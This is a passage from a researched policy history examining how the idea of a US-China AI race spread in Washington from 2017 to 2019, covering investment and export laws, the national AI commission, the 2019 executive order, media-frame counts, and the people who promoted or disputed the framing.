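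Their figures are weaker evidence of a Chinese strategy than the study's title implies. Deals that included a Chinese fund usually had other investors too, so the percentages do not show how much of the money was Chinese. Brown and Singh also found that Chinese investors favored the same technologies as American ones, as would be expected if they were seeking profit. They acknowledged that Chinese investment abroad had commercial motives, including hedging against a falling currency, and that the U.S. government had no overall view of how fast technology was moving to China. The study shows that Chinese investors had a growing opportunity to learn from American start-ups, but it offers much less evidence of how often they used it or passed on what they learned.

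The study was nevertheless influential. Hanke called it one of the "analytical underpinnings" of Cornyn's effort, and Presidential Innovation Fellows, the federal fellowship program in which Brown served, still presents the study and the law together in *Exploring China's Technology Transfer Strategy*. Cornyn had introduced his bill on 8 November 2017, two months before the study's publication, so the study supplied numbers for a case he was already making.

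Trump signed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act on 13 August 2018, as part of the annual defense authorization act. It lets CFIUS review some investments that don't give the investor control of a company, if the company works with critical technology, runs critical infrastructure or holds sensitive personal data. The investor must also gain access to non-public technical information, a board or observer seat, or a say in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. The rules apply to investors from many countries, but the law also requires the commerce secretary to report on Chinese investment every two years through 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Hanke testified that the law was about "China and technology".

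Cornyn had also wanted CFIUS to review joint ventures abroad, through which an American company could transfer its know-how to a Chinese partner. According to Hanke, who had helped write the bill, companies with large operations in China fought this until Congress dropped it. Congress instead left the problem to the Commerce Department under the companion Export Control Reform Act. Section 1758 of that law requires the department to lead a process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and to control their export. Technologies controlled under this section also count as "critical", which allows CFIUS to review minority stakes in the companies that develop them.

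On 19 November 2018 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (2018) asked the public how it should identify emerging technologies. AI and machine learning made up one of the 14 broad categories it listed, with examples ranging from computer vision and speech processing to specialized chips. Crowell & Moring's *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control for Export* (2018) observed that the categories largely matched those in the DIUx study. The notice restricted nothing by itself, but it showed how wide a range of technologies officials were willing to consider controlling. Export controls on everything in the AI category would have covered much of the ordinary work of American software companies.

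Other members of Congress treated AI as a general policy issue. Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, led a House subcommittee on information technology that held three hearings on AI between February and April 2018. Their report that September, *Rise of the Machines*, dealt mainly with lost jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use. The race with China was one of several reasons it gave for paying attention to AI. It warned that the United States could not keep its lead in AI without political leadership, pointed to the rapid growth of Chinese research spending, and called for more federal research funding.

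The defense act that contained the investment and export laws also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Representative Elise Stefanik of New York had proposed such a commission in March 2018, two months before Mattis asked Trump for one. Congress told the commission's 15 members to examine American competitiveness, ways to keep a technological advantage, foreign investment, the workforce, ethics and the risks of military AI. The mandate refers to foreign countries in general. EPIC (2020), a privacy group, obtained Pentagon records that show the commission received $10 million from the defense budget and list Safra Catz, then co-chief executive of Oracle, as a member. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, became chairman, with Robert Work as his deputy.

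The commission had a broad mandate, but its members were more direct about China than Congress had been in the law that created the commission. In their interim report of 4 November 2019, about a year after the commission was created, they made rivalry with China a central concern and said that AI could not be separated from the emerging strategic competition with China. They organized their work around research, military use, talent, protection of American technology and cooperation with other countries.

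### The White House

The White House gave AI less attention at first. Its December 2017 National Security Strategy called AI critical to growth and security, but C4ISRNET's *Alexa, how does the US lead in military AI?* (2018) noted that the administration's plans for advancing it remained unclear.

On 10 May 2018 the administration held a summit on AI for American industry, which dealt mostly with domestic subjects such as research, workers' skills, obstacles to innovation and uses in particular industries. The White House summary described companies sharing ways to help their workers, grow and serve customers better. The White House also announced a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which brought together officials from the main research agencies, the Pentagon and the National Security Council. Mattis apparently found this arrangement insufficient later that month.

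Nine months later Trump set up the American AI Initiative with Executive Order 13859, the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The order begins from a position of strength. It states that the United States "is the world leader" in AI research and deployment, and treats the task as keeping that lead. Five principles follow:

1. Drive technological breakthroughs across government, industry and universities.
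2. Develop technical standards and reduce barriers to testing and using AI safely.
3. Train workers to develop and apply AI.
4. Build public trust, and protect civil liberties, privacy and American values.
5. Promote an international environment that is open to American AI companies, while protecting critical technology from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations".

The order's six objectives cover much the same topics: investment in research, access to federal data and computing, fewer barriers, better standards, training, and a plan to protect the American advantage. Trump then gave agencies specific tasks, most with deadlines counted from the date of the order.

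| Subject | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Agencies treat AI as a priority in their budgets, then identify the programs concerned and estimate the spending | Yearly, within 90 days of receiving appropriations |
| Data | The White House budget office asks the public which federal data and models need better access or quality | 90 days |
| Computing | Six agencies give AI work priority on high-performance computers; the Select Committee reports on cloud computing | None for the first task; 180 days for the second |
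| Regulation | The budget office issues guidance on how agencies should regulate AI, after publishing a draft for comment | 180 days |
| Standards | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans the government's part in setting technical standards | 180 days |
| Training | Agencies consider AI a priority in existing fellowships, with preference for American citizens; the Select Committee recommends education measures | None for the first task; 90 days for the second |
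| Protection | The national security adviser organizes an action plan | 120 days |

These are mostly instructions to review, report and plan. Even the central one, on research, asks agencies to "consider" AI a priority "as appropriate" to their missions. The regulatory guidance leaned toward light regulation, since the budget office had to look for ways to reduce barriers to AI use as well as to protect privacy and civil liberties. American Action Forum's *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) pointed out that the order did not bind independent agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, which the think tank considered the most important regulator of AI. NIST finished its plan on time in August 2019. The budget office published its draft guidance only in January 2020, about five months after the final version was due.

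The order names no rival country, as Chinese state media noticed immediately. A Xinhua report in CGTN's *Trump signs AI initiative to ensure American leadership* (2019) remarked that the initiative promised protection against competitors and adversaries without specifying any. Xinhua also complained that it favored international "engagement" over cooperation. This was only partly fair, because the order does call for collaboration with "foreign partners and allies", though China was evidently not among them. A year earlier the Pentagon had called China a "strategic competitor", so security officials could have had little doubt that the order meant China.

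The order's most competitive provision was an action plan to protect the American advantage in AI "against strategic competitors and foreign adversaries". Trump ordered the plan under a separate national security memorandum of the same day, *Protecting the United States Advantage in Artificial Intelligence and Related Critical Technologies*. Agencies had to apply the plan to all their AI activities once the president approved it, but the order allowed it to be classified in whole or in part. The public part of the policy was therefore largely about research, data and training.

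Critics objected that the initiative brought no new money. American Action Forum noted that the order did not mention raising total federal research spending, as the Obama administration had wanted. The group suggested, though, that the total might already be about right and that too little of it was going to AI, in which case setting priorities could help. At the time of the 2018 summit, the White House said it had "prioritized funding" for AI research. An executive order could not have added money, because Congress controls appropriations, and Trump's order was subject to the availability of those funds.

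The administration published its first count of spending on civilian AI research in September 2019. The total was close to the Obama administration's figure for 2015, but the earlier figure included some military research, so comparing the two does not show whether spending had grown. In February 2020 the White House proposed doubling civilian spending on AI research within two years.

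## How far had the race framing spread by 2019, who promoted it and who disputed it?

By 2019 the race framing was common in Washington's speeches and strategy papers, but most American news coverage of AI did not use it. The best attempts to count its uses are two studies from CSET, a Georgetown research group.

### Counting the uses

For *Mainframes*, researchers at CSET searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 in the news agency Reuters, the military news site Defense One and the journal *Foreign Affairs*. They looked for the "competition frame", their term for any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors. Phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent" counted. The researchers also recorded whether each article used the frame to explain the world, used it to urge change, or criticized it.

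The number of articles that framed AI as a race grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China published its AI plan. Most of these articles used the framing to explain, but an increasing share used it to urge change or criticized it. Both were more common in Defense One, which carries opinion as well as news, than in Reuters. The Americans most often connected with calls for change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. The foreign actors most often connected with such calls were the French and Russian governments.

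After its early peak, the race framing's share of AI coverage fell because coverage grew faster than use of the framing. Readers could still have seen it more often, so the falling share does not mean that people were losing interest in a race with China. The count also includes rivalry between companies and between any two countries, so it does not measure the contest with China separately.

In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. They checked the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI for four frames: competition, killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. Only 3,207 of these, or 2.6 percent, used any of the four. Competition was the most common, with 1,702 occurrences, but 728 of those date from 2020, leaving 974 from 2012 through 2019.

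These figures are probably too low. The search counted an article only if a word such as "battle", "rivalry" or "Sputnik" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so it could miss an article warning that China was about to overtake the United States. The search also picked up a lot of ordinary business competition. Articles with the competition frame mentioned Google more than any other organization, and PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, accounted for more than a fifth of the frame's occurrences.

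Neither study examined speeches, hearings or internal memos, so neither can show what share of Washington's officials believed there was a race. *Mainframes* comes closer because it covers Defense One and *Foreign Affairs*, which officials and defense analysts read and write for. It identifies the groups that used race talk to urge action, but not how many of their colleagues agreed with them.

### The promoters and their interests

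In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave a timetable for the race at a summit on AI and security held by the think tank CNAS. He said he had read China's strategy and found it simple: China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030.

People have often repeated this as Schmidt's forecast, but the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that he was describing what he took the Chinese government to have said. He paraphrased it loosely, since the plan does not mention overtaking the United States. When an audience member asked for his own estimate, Schmidt gave a much milder one. He assumed the American lead would last another five years, after which the two countries might be level, and he found it hard to see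 how China could have moved ahead by then. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) quoted part of this estimate but put the more alarming date in the headline.

The same questioner had claimed that China could spend "orders of magnitude" more capital on AI than the United States, and Schmidt did not dispute it. A rough later estimate by CSET puts the two governments' spending on AI research at about the same order of magnitude.

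Schmidt wanted more federal money for basic research and an immigration policy that would admit AI scientists from countries such as Iran. He compared the moment to Sputnik and said it did not matter to him whether the country acted out of fear or a wish to lead. Defense One reported that he disliked the term "arms race", partly because he thought defining AI as a weapon was limiting.

He had obvious interests at stake. He chaired both Alphabet and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, and told the audience that he wanted the Iranian scientists to work for Google. Fortune (2020) pointed to his investments in AI start-ups and his huge holding in Alphabet, and wrote that he and politicians appeared to be stoking fears of Chinese dominance. But research grants and visas would also have helped universities and Google's competitors, so his stake is a weak reason to dismiss his proposals.

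CNAS continued to make the argument. Gregory Allen, who had helped prepare the transcript of Schmidt's speech, called the speech a "wake-up call" in the December 2017 commentary that compared AlphaGo to Sputnik. According to Allen, some people in the military and Silicon Valley had scoffed at China's plan because they thought Chinese companies could only copy. He answered that Chinese programmers routinely won international machine-learning competitions and that Baidu had built a speech system with better-than-human performance. This was fair evidence of ability, but he also wrote that China had announced it would lead the world in AI by 2025. The plan's date for becoming the primary center of AI innovation was 2030. By 2020 CNAS was asking for $25 billion a year in federal AI research spending by 2025, its senior fellow Martijn Rasser told Fortune. The White House was then proposing $2 billion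 a year for non-military research by 2022.

In 2017, Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep pace, according to a *New Yorker* report relayed by Transformer. One official later concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer cites no evidence that such a project existed, and China's public plan did not resemble one. Altman's pitch shows that at least one AI developer saw the race as a way to raise money. Because he made it in private, it can't have done much to spread the idea among the public.

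Transformer, a publication that criticizes the race framing, discloses its own connections to the dispute. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation has also funded CSET, which counted uses of the framing, and once gave $30 million to OpenAI, which has been accused of exploiting the framing.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, cited Chinese competition when discussing regulation with two Senate committees on 10 April 2018 (U.S. Senate, *Facebook, Social Media Privacy, and the Use and Abuse of Data*, 2018). Senators were considering new rules after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. When Orrin Hatch of Utah asked what sort of regulation would not help, Zuckerberg brought up face recognition. VentureBeat quoted him as saying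 that companies should obtain special consent for it, but that Americans had to be able to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

Transformer describes this as an early case of a technology company using the race to fend off oversight. That reading is reasonable, since Facebook had an obvious interest in light rules. But Hatch had invited Zuckerberg to name a harmful restriction, and Zuckerberg accepted one restriction in the same answer. Defense officials used the argument for a different purpose. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he called on technology companies to work with the military.

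### The case against race talk

Many critics objected that AI is the wrong sort of thing to have an arms race over, though few denied that China was ambitious. Countries in an arms race build more of a particular weapon, such as battleships or missiles, and each can roughly count what the other has. AI is a set of general-purpose methods that people use in translation, medicine, advertising and military targeting, and a lead in one may be worth little in another. Heather Roff argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that the AI "arms race" is not really an arms race, and Tim Hwang and Alex Pascal took the same position in *Foreign Policy* that December. The CSET researchers cited both articles and wrote that the arms-race narrative "obscures more than it reveals" about which applications deserve priority.

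A government that believes it is racing for "AI" has a reason to fund or restrict nearly everything called AI, as the Commerce Department's broad 2018 list suggests.

The usual reply was that China's plans and its military's interest in AI were real, whatever one called the contest. Kania's study of Chinese military writing provided the best evidence for this. A technology can also have many peaceful uses and still change the balance of power. But these points justify the worry about China much better than they justify the race metaphor, and Kania seems to have thought so too. In April 2018 she published "The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race" in Defense One, and in December 2019 she and Andrew Imbrie, who was lead author on *Contending Frames*, wrote a CSET paper on how the great powers could engage with one another on AI safety.

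Other critics worried about what race talk might cause. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) thought that both the narrative and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced it wanted to lead.

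Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled how corner-cutting could happen in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winning team's precautions determine the chance of a disaster. Adding more teams, or making them more hostile to one another, can increase that chance. If the model is right, persuading people that a hostile rival is close behind could be dangerous even if the claim is false.

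From 2017 to 2019, the concern that a race would weaken AI safety was mostly a warning about the future, since Congress and the White House had few AI safety rules to weaken. In its public AI strategy, the Pentagon even offered to share safety procedures with other nations. The nearest example from these years is Zuckerberg's testimony, in which he cited Chinese competition as a reason to limit regulation.

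*Yellow Techno-Peril*, a later article, argues that the rhetoric of an American arms race with China is also deeply racialized, an objection it says earlier critics had largely passed over.

### A race to what?

The more recent criticism is mainly about a race to AGI, a contest to be the first to build a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Between 2017 and 2019, people in Washington who spoke of an AI race usually meant a different contest, over whose companies would lead the market and whose armed forces would make better use of the technology.

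The two differ most in how much a lead matters. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning of those who expect the winner of an AGI race to dominate. They expect AI systems to eventually do AI research themselves, which would speed up progress and widen the leader's advantage, because its systems would be better at improving their successors. The leader could then develop weapons that neutralize everyone else's defenses, so even a small lead at the right moment could become permanent. A lead in face recognition or in software that analyzes drone footage has no comparable effect, because a country that falls behind can still catch up.

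China became central to American thinking about AGI only later. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, Paul Triolo, who had helped interpret China's plan in 2017, describes how a general concern in 2021 and 2022 about misuse of advanced AI became a concern that China might reach AGI first. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Altman's pitch to the intelligence officials was therefore unusually early. Seven years later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States start a "Manhattan Project-like program" of its own to acquire AGI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

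Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-author of the 2018 paper on race rhetoric, has become a leading critic of this later idea. According to Rendall and colleagues, he holds that people and organizations associated with the United States created and promoted almost all of the narrative of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy built around long-term development. He calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because it could become self-fulfilling. But in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he finds it plausible that AI will one day let a leader keep its position indefinitely.

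The evidence about China's government mostly supports him. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, Beijing's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It also notes that the state has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious national AGI project would require. China's five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Chinese companies are a partial exception. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, although Transformer puts their investment at a fraction of what Western laboratories spend.

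This verdict needs qualifying for 2017. China's plan was openly competitive, so Americans did not invent the industrial contest, but they added the assumption that China's gain would be America's loss. Schmidt made this assumption when he presented a list of Chinese goals as a schedule for overtaking the United States.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also blames technology companies for promoting the race. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which he wrote with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, describes an industry that has used the race to argue for military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. Transformer's article on the subject draws heavily on that paper. Samm Sacks of New America told the magazine it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

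Anthropic has called for tighter controls on chip exports so that China does not build powerful AI first, while the chipmaker Nvidia has argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Most of the article's examples come from after 2019. Its earlier ones are Zuckerberg's testimony, Altman's reported pitch and the sponsored article by Booz Allen and CSIS. These show that companies used the framing early, but not that they created it.

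Yujia He and Richard Heeks put more of the responsibility on governments. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, they reviewed the literature and concluded that state actors and policy commentators largely drove the Cold War version of the story, because they saw AI's combination of civilian and military uses as a national security matter. Their account fits the early years better, since Cornyn's staff and the Pentagon were already working on Chinese investment in American technology before Zuckerberg testified and before China published its plan.
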